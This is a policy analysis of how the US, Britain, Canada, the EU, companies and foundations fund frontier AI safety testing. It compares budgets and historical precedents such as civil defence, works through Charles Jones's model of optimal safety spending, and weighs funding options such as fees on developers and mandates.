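Britain has spent much more than the United States on testing frontier models. In 2023 ministers promised £100 million for a taskforce that soon became the AI Safety Institute and was renamed the AI Security Institute in February 2025. Its budget for 2025–26 was £66 million (about $88 million), nearly nine times CAISI's. The British economy is roughly an eighth the size of the American one, so Britain was spending about 70 times as much relative to GDP.

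This comparison somewhat exaggerates the difference. CAISI can draw on NIST's laboratories and on other agencies that know about nuclear weapons and cyberattacks, and their own budgets pay for that help. The British institute also does more of its own research, including on how to keep AI systems under human control, and employs more than 100 technical staff. But Britain's funding would still be larger if the US figure included all $55 million of NIST's AI money.

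The British money arrived quickly partly because ministers could create the taskforce without an act of Parliament. The Treasury now funds its successor through a spending review that covers several years, but a later government could close that body without an act too.

In its 2024 budget, Canada promised C$50 million over five years for an AI safety institute. This was about 2% of a C$2.4 billion AI package, most of which was for computing power. The institute's funding averages C$10 million a year (about US$7 million), which is well above the American sum relative to the size of the economy.

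The European Union's approach is nearly the opposite of the American one. Under the AI Act of 2024, its AI Office can demand information from developers of general-purpose models, evaluate the models and fine companies that break the rules. The office had about 125 staff in 2025, but many of them worked on promoting AI or on other parts of the law, so its total budget would be a poor measure of spending on safety.

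| Body | Public money per year | How long the money lasts | Legal basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI, United States | Up to $10 million in fiscal 2026 | One year at a time | No law of its own |
| AI Security Institute, Britain | £66 million in 2025–26 | Several years, through a spending review | No law of its own |
| AI Safety Institute, Canada | C$10 million on average | Five years from 2024 | No law of its own |
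| AI Office, European Union | No separate figure for frontier safety | Part of the EU's multi-year budget | AI Act of 2024 |

The strongest legal basis and the largest known budget therefore belong to different bodies. A testing institute with money but no legal powers can learn a great deal as long as companies cooperate, while the European office can require them to cooperate. The law also makes developers of the most powerful models assess and reduce the risks themselves, so companies rather than taxpayers must pay for much of the work. Public budgets leave out that spending, much as Switzerland's federal budget leaves out most of the cost of its shelters.

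### Companies and foundations

The companies that build frontier models probably spend far more on safety than governments do, but nobody has a reliable total. Some work, such as training a model to follow instructions accurately, can make the model both safer and more useful, and each company can decide how much of that work to call safety.

Company promises are not much help either. In July 2023 OpenAI said it would devote 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to a team working on how to control AI systems much more capable than people. The following year Fortune reported that the team, which OpenAI had by then dissolved, had never received anything close to that share. No outsider could have enforced the promise, and OpenAI had not said how or when it would count the 20%.

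Foundations publish better figures because they announce their grants. Early in 2025 Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), the largest foundation in the field, said it expected to spend about $40 million over five months on technical AI safety research. That single call for proposals was worth four times CAISI's yearly budget.

In July 2025 the British institute launched a £15 million fund for research on controlling advanced AI, with contributions from its Canadian counterpart, Amazon, Anthropic and the philanthropy Schmidt Sciences. Private contributions like these supplement a small public budget, but an institute that tests a company's models has reason to be careful about taking that company's money.

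Private funders cannot easily pay for the most sensitive tests, however large their budgets, because much of the information needed is classified. For example, testers can't tell whether a model would help someone build a nuclear weapon unless they know which of its answers are correct. H.R. 9363 would let CAISI run classified evaluations for this reason.

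## Where the precedents fit frontier AI and where they do not

Frontier AI shares several features with hazards that legislatures have underfunded before. One is that spending needs are hard to specify. In 2026 Representative Obernolte could not tell his committee exactly how much money CAISI needed, and in 1951 civil defence officials could not say what $250 million for shelters would buy. But with AI, a few companies create the danger while building something people want, and the technology changes much faster than Congress can appropriate money.

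### An AI equivalent of a shelter place

By September 1951 the civil defence agency could at least give the Senate a cost per shelter place, whereas the debate over CAISI has had no comparable unit for expressing costs.

The closest equivalent is probably a thorough assessment of one model for one kind of danger. A recent project suggests roughly what that would cost. In autumn 2026, METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, studied how much AI was speeding up research at the AI company Anthropic. Four METR researchers spent 11 weeks there, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). At an assumed $300,000 a year per specialist, those 44 weeks of work would cost about $250,000.

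Suppose companies release ten frontier models a year, and the government assesses each for five dangers, such as help with biological weapons. At METR's pace, the 50 assessments would take about 42 specialists, who would cost roughly $13 million. They would also need computing power. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that its median researcher was using $2,400 worth of AI agents a day in October, at list prices, or about $600,000 over a working year. If each specialist used as much, the total would be around $38 million, nearly four times CAISI's budget but well below $100 million.

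The numbers of models and dangers are invented, and some assessments would take much more work than METR's. Still, a committee would find this kind of request harder to cut than a round figure, because cutting it would mean deciding which models or dangers to leave untested.

An assessment protects people less directly than a shelter place does, because testers can only find a danger and somebody else has to fix it. An assessment may also be out of date when the company releases its next model, whereas a basement marked as a shelter stays useful for decades.

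For some dangers, nobody yet knows how to test a model. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) examined OpenAI's published plan for AI regulation and found that most of what the plan needed to work did not yet exist, including measurement methods, defined thresholds and organisations to carry out the assessments. A funding request should therefore list the cost of developing new tests separately from the cost of using existing ones. Congress tracked the year 2000 repairs by the share of critical systems that were ready. It could similarly track the share of frontier models that the government had tested for each danger before release.

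### Familiar problems

Successful AI safety work would be about as hard to see as the year 2000 repairs. If testers found that a model could help someone make a dangerous virus, and the company fixed it before release, the public would see an ordinary product launch. A testing office could count the dangerous models it caught, much as the programme to dismantle Soviet weapons counted missiles, but it would probably have to keep the worst cases secret.

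The probability of a catastrophe is also in dispute, as it was for swine flu. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers whose median estimate of the existential risk from AI was 5% or 10%, depending on the question's wording. In November 2026, Paul Christiano, an OpenAI board member speaking personally, saw a "reasonable chance" of a disaster within six months that would kill very large numbers of people or overthrow the government. But *Mother Jones* notes that most people who fear such outcomes think they are more likely to be a few years away.

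Incidents draw attention to AI much as the Chelyabinsk meteor drew attention to asteroids. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) describes several bills that lawmakers proposed around or soon after the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face. One would require developers to be able to shut their systems down. Another would have NIST work out how to detect and control AI agents.

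OpenAI responded to the attack faster than Congress did. Its researchers' recorded work on safety and alignment rose by 77% between January and September, and OpenAI says the growth picked up significantly after the attack. A company can reassign its staff within weeks. More than four months after the attack, CAISI was still running on stopgap funding at the previous year's rate. If a worse incident brings a large appropriation, the money may not last. In the case of the shelter programme, civil defence lost two-thirds of its 1962 increase within a year.

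### High public worry

Most rare hazards worry few people until they strike, but AI already worries a majority. In an AP-NORC poll published in October 2026, 64% of American adults said AI was developing too fast and 8% said too slowly. In a Quinnipiac poll that September, 73% were at least somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. Wiblin writes in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster* that four in five Americans, including almost 80% of Republicans, want the government to keep AI safety rules even if the rules slow development.

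These polls cover the speed, danger and regulation of AI. They don't show that voters want more spending on testing models or would reward a member of Congress who voted for it. Americans were enthusiastic about fallout shelters in 1961, yet hardly any built one. AI did apparently matter in the November 2026 elections, though Wiblin ranks it only fourth or fifth among the causes of the backlash against the governing party.

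High concern may help a budget request more than it helps a new law. Democrats won at least 250 House seats and 56 Senate seats, so a separate AI bill would need some Republican votes to reach 60 in the Senate, and 67 senators and 290 representatives to override a veto. A few tens of millions of dollars for CAISI could go into a spending bill that Congress has to pass anyway. President Trump is hostile to strict regulation, but his budget requested an increase for CAISI, so he would have little reason to veto a spending bill over this.

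### Companies and the gains from AI

Unlike asteroids and storms, frontier AI models come from a small number of identifiable companies, which a government can charge, regulate or hold liable for harm. The year 2000 computer problem was similar in that the owners of old systems paid for most of the repairs themselves.

Unlike an asteroid, frontier AI could also bring enormous benefits. In a slide presentation, Jones (2025) asks what risk people should accept if AI would greatly speed up growth but might kill everyone. The answer depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. If a 1% rise in consumption is worth the same to rich and poor, people should accept a risk of up to 33%. If a 1% rise is worth less to the rich, the limit drops to 2% or less, because people who are already well off gain little from consuming more. But if AI would also halve death rates,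 for example by curing cancer, the limit is about 25% even in this second case.

These gains are a good argument against a long pause, but not against testing, which could reduce the risk while keeping most of the gains. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, wants to slow AI development but not stop it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because of AI's potential benefits and partly because authoritarian states might get ahead.

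### When money cannot buy access

With more money, the civil defence agency could have surveyed more basements. An AI testing office also needs people who understand frontier models and companies willing to give them access. The example above needs 42 specialists, but H.R. 9363 would let the government hire only 15 technical experts on special terms. The other 27 would have to accept ordinary civil service conditions or come from elsewhere in government.

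METR's work at Anthropic shows how much outside assessment depends on the company. METR concluded that AI development there was going very roughly twice as fast as in earlier years. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic, which had the right to remove non-public information, removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold confidential information that could speed up other developers. That concern is reasonable, since publication could make the race faster, but the removals leave outsiders unable to check the conclusion.

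Anthropic has offered six staff at the evaluator METR access similar to its own employees'. But companies set the policies on how much evaluators can see, and Mother Jones contrasts this with the much stricter independence of bank examiners. The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?* reports that METR has only about 30 staff and gets free computing credits from the major AI companies. A public grant could replace those credits, but it could not force companies to give evaluators access to their files.

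A larger budget for CAISI could go unspent, as the money for securing Soviet weapons did at first while officials negotiated with Russia. However, Congress can order an American company to admit inspectors, a power it does not have over Russia.

### An 18-month budget for a technology that doubles in four

METR measures AI progress by a model's time horizon, which is how long skilled humans take to do tasks that the model completes in half of its attempts. METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) puts the doubling time at about 3.6 months. The best public models had reached a time horizon of about 27 hours on tasks with checkable answers.

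An American agency first plans its budget about 18 months before the fiscal year starts. In that time the horizon would double five times, growing 32-fold from 27 hours to about 860, or roughly five months of full-time work. The result depends heavily on the doubling time. In January, METR (2026) estimated a doubling time of 131 days, or 4.3 months, using models released since 2023. *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* (Fist, Khan and colleagues) gives seven months for software development.

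| Doubling time | Growth in 18 months |
|---|---|
| 3.6 months | 32 times |
| 4.3 months | 18 times |
| 7 months | 6 times |

METR's time horizon trend is more reliable than its estimate for any one model. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the trend to allow for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but a consistent error in the human times could make the time horizons wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

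Tests with clear answers may also exaggerate what AI can do at work. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that data from inside OpenAI and Google show much shorter horizons and slower growth. In October 2026, OpenAI's agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. This suggests a horizon of a few hours, rather than 27, on the company's real work. METR's staff asked models to design new evaluations and found none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). CAISI therefore can't yet leave the design of its tests to AI.

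OpenAI's success rate doubled in seven months, much less than one budget cycle. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares the slowness of political institutions to that of Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings*. The hydrogen bomb made Caldwell's blast shelters obsolete in under two years, and a detailed plan for testing AI could become obsolete even faster. Congress can reduce this problem by funding staff and computing power without specifying the tests in advance.

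### Jones's model of how much to spend

Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford, has estimated how much a country should spend to reduce AI's existential risk. Jones starts from COVID-19, which had a death rate of about 0.3% and led Americans to give up nearly 4% of GDP, largely by limiting their own activity. Jones doesn't argue that this was the right amount, but uses the same method of valuing lives. US agencies value a life at about $10 million, so avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 per person, which is more than annual GDP per person, about $85,000.

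In the model, people divide their income between consumption and safety. At the end of a period, normally ten years, AI either kills everyone or never does. People should keep adding to safety spending until the last dollar would be worth as much to them as consumption. This gives the formula

*s ÷ (1 − s) = η × δ × V*

Here *s* is the share of income spent on safety, δ is the risk, η is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%, and *V* is the value of a person's remaining life divided by yearly consumption. If η is 0.01, the risk is 1% and *V* is 180, the right-hand side is 1.8%, so people should spend about 1.8% of income.

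The full calculation lets η change with spending. Its baseline assumptions are:

- Without any spending, the risk is 1%.
- Spending can remove at most half of that risk.
- Spending equal to one year's GDP would remove half of the removable part, and another year's GDP would remove half of what was left.
- Future generations count for nothing.

Under these assumptions, Jones finds that the best amount to spend is 15.8% of GDP a year for ten years, which would lower the risk from 1% to 0.67%. The table shows what happens when one assumption changes.

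| Assumption changed | Best yearly spending, share of GDP |
|---|---|
| None | 15.8% |
| Risk is 0.5% | 8.3% |
| Risk is 2% | 23.2% |
| Spending can remove only 20% of the risk | 5.9% |
| A year's GDP removes 20% of the removable part | 7.2% |
| A life is worth $5 million | 8.3% |
| The danger comes after 20 years | 10.2% |
| One future generation also counts | 29.5% |

Jones also ran 10 million simulations with randomly chosen assumptions, including a risk between 0% and 2%. The best level of spending averaged 8.1% of GDP. It was at least 1% in 65% of the simulations, but zero in 33%. Spending nothing is best if the risk is only 0.1%, or if spending is one-fifth as effective as in the baseline.

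The baseline result is hard to reconcile with Jones's other figures. Jones values removing all the removable risk at 60% of one year's GDP. Spending 15.8% of GDP a year for ten years would total 158% of one year's GDP and remove only two-thirds of that risk, so people would pay about four times what the protection is worth to them.

The likely cause is that the calculation counts the benefit of ten years of safety spending but only one year's cost. If the cost covers all ten years, the best level of spending is zero at a 1% risk and rises above zero only when the risk exceeds about 2.4%. At a 5% risk, it is 8.3% of GDP. Jones's case for very large spending therefore holds for someone who accepts the median estimate in the survey of researchers, but not for someone who thinks the risk is 1%, unless they also care about future generations or expect spending to be much more effective.

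In the abstract of the book-chapter version, Jones repeated the conclusion that spending at least 1% of GDP is usually justified. In January 2026 he told Stanford's business school that he could not say exactly what the right number was, according to Gilson (2026).

Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, reach an even larger figure with a different model. Even with the lowest risk estimates among AI experts, they find that a government acting in everyone's interest would give up at least 10% of consumption every year to avoid existential risk. They compare against a future in which AI is certain to be safe, and their baseline assumes that AI raises growth to 30% a year. Much of the value protected in their model therefore comes from gains that may never happen.

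### The sceptics' case

Critics of such large figures can argue that nobody knows the inputs well enough. There are no past AI catastrophes to count. The survey's median doubled with a change of wording, which suggests that many researchers did not have a firm estimate. On the corrected calculation, lowering the assumed risk from 5% to 2% changes the optimal spending from 8.3% of GDP to nothing, and nobody can reliably distinguish between those two risks with the available evidence.

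The effectiveness of spending is even less certain than the risk. Jones assumes that spending a year's GDP would remove half of the removable danger, but no country has tried anything similar. A flu vaccine, by contrast, can be tested on volunteers. *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) adds that work such as Jones's assumes a superintelligent AI with the wrong goals would harm people, without considering what incentives it would have to help them.

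This is a strong case against spending 1% of American GDP, or about $290 billion a year, based on a model. It is a much weaker case against the sums Congress is considering. At $100 million a year, CAISI would cost $1 billion over ten years. If each life is valued at $10 million, that spending would be worthwhile if it saved 100 American lives on average. Among 340 million people, that means lowering the risk of extinction by about 1 in 3.4 million, for example from 1% to 0.99997%.

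Almost any $1 billion programme passes this test if someone imagines a bad enough disaster, so the case for a programme has to rest on what it would do. A testing office would also look for smaller dangers that already exist, such as models that can break into computer systems, and Congress can judge the value of that work without agreeing on the probability of extinction.

### Four ways to pay

| Method | Closest precedents | What it leaves uncovered |
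|---|---|---|
| Annual appropriation | Civil defence, the asteroid telescope | Steady funding, access to models |
| Multi-year fund | Dutch Delta Fund, American prevention fund, year 2000 reserve | Access to models |
| Industry fees | Swiss shelter contributions | Developers outside the country |
| Mandates on developers | Swiss builders, Californian hospitals | Public experts to check the work |

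**Annual appropriation.** An extra $90 million for CAISI would be about 0.1% of the Senate's $81.1 billion bill, but the subcommittee would have to take it from programmes such as scientific research or law enforcement. A clear unit of cost would help but might not be enough. Caldwell had better figures in 1952 and still got no shelter money. Annual funding also makes hiring harder, because specialists have little reason to leave well-paid jobs for posts that might disappear at the next budget.

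Congress could set up a five-year fund of $500 million and release part of it only when certain conditions were met, such as AI systems carrying out a given share of AI research on their own. Testing could then expand without waiting for the next budget. The year 2000 reserve worked similarly.

Congress could divert money from an AI fund as easily as it did from the American prevention fund. An AI fund might get some of the Dutch fund's protection if an independent official published a list of frontier models that the government had not tested.

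Jones asks whether governments should tax the chips used for AI and spend the revenue on safety research. A chip tax would be simple to collect, but it would also fall on hospitals and universities that use the chips for harmless work. A fee on the largest developers would be better targeted. It could apply to developers of models that took more than 10^26 computing operations to train, the threshold used in a bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*.

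Sharing a $100 million budget equally among five frontier companies would not hold any of them back. Each would pay $20 million, which is roughly the list price of the AI agents that 33 typical OpenAI researchers would use in a year.

A government can set a fee too low or spend the revenue on other things, as happened with the Swiss shelter contributions. An agency that depends on five companies for its budget may hesitate to block their products. Unless the law lets the agency keep the fees automatically, the appropriations committees can limit what it spends.

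**Mandates on developers.** Congress could instead make companies pay for safety work directly. On 30 November 2026 Amodei proposed a law based on five principles:

- Companies would assess the risks of models they train or use internally, as well as those they release.
- Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test the models.
- Independent evaluators would work inside the companies, with access like that of employees.
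- A company would wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to help build the next one.
- The government could block training or use if a model's abilities passed certain limits without matching improvements in safety.

According to InfoCom's Greek report *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026), the plan would keep companies liable for harm even if they followed the rules, and would let states pass stricter laws. The plan's 90-day wait is about four-fifths of METR's latest doubling time, so once passed, the law would keep pace with the technology, which annual budgets cannot do. Anthropic is already trying a shorter wait of 14 days.

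Other proposals overlap with Amodei's. The Frontier Act, from Obernolte and Trahan, would let the government license independent assessors and suspend a company's work if there were an "imminent catastrophic risk". The Hawley-Blumenthal bill would require developers to submit their most powerful models to the Energy Department for testing before release, and would impose daily fines on those that refused.

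Axios reported in December 2026 that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", the term for companies shaping rules to suit themselves. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, made a fuller version of the argument, quoted in Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). Le Pogam thinks that large firms can afford many lawyers and would use the rules to keep out competitors. Le Pogam also objects that Amodei says nothing about how to control the officials who could stop a model.

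The concern about competitors is weaker if the rules apply only above a high threshold, because a small company would be exempt until it trained a frontier model. The concern still applies to a company trying to become the sixth frontier developer. The concern about who writes the standards is more serious, because the companies know more about their models than anyone in government. The Decoder reports that an earlier Anthropic plan would require evaluators with no financial ties to the developer, and a system for rating and assigning them so that companies could not choose the most lenient. That would help, but Congress would also need advisers who did not work for the companies.

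Some critics think Amodei's plan is too weak. Representative Greg Casar wants to ban AI that is too powerful for people to control, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026). A ban would need even more inspection than a testing rule, because the government would have to find out whether anyone was breaking it.

The Swiss and Californian mandates suggest that a rule is easier to enforce on something new than on something people already use. A government could likewise block an unreleased model more easily than one that millions of people and businesses depend on. Mandatory tests should therefore come before release, and tests for dangers that arise inside the company should come before internal use.

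A mandate moves most, but not all, of the cost off the public budget. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* itself calls on governments and industry to make sure independent evaluators have enough money and access. Even if companies paid for every test, a public agency would have to set the standards, read the results and recognise a bad test. CAISI is the obvious candidate, and its current budget would pay for about 11 specialists if each used as much computing power as a typical OpenAI researcher.
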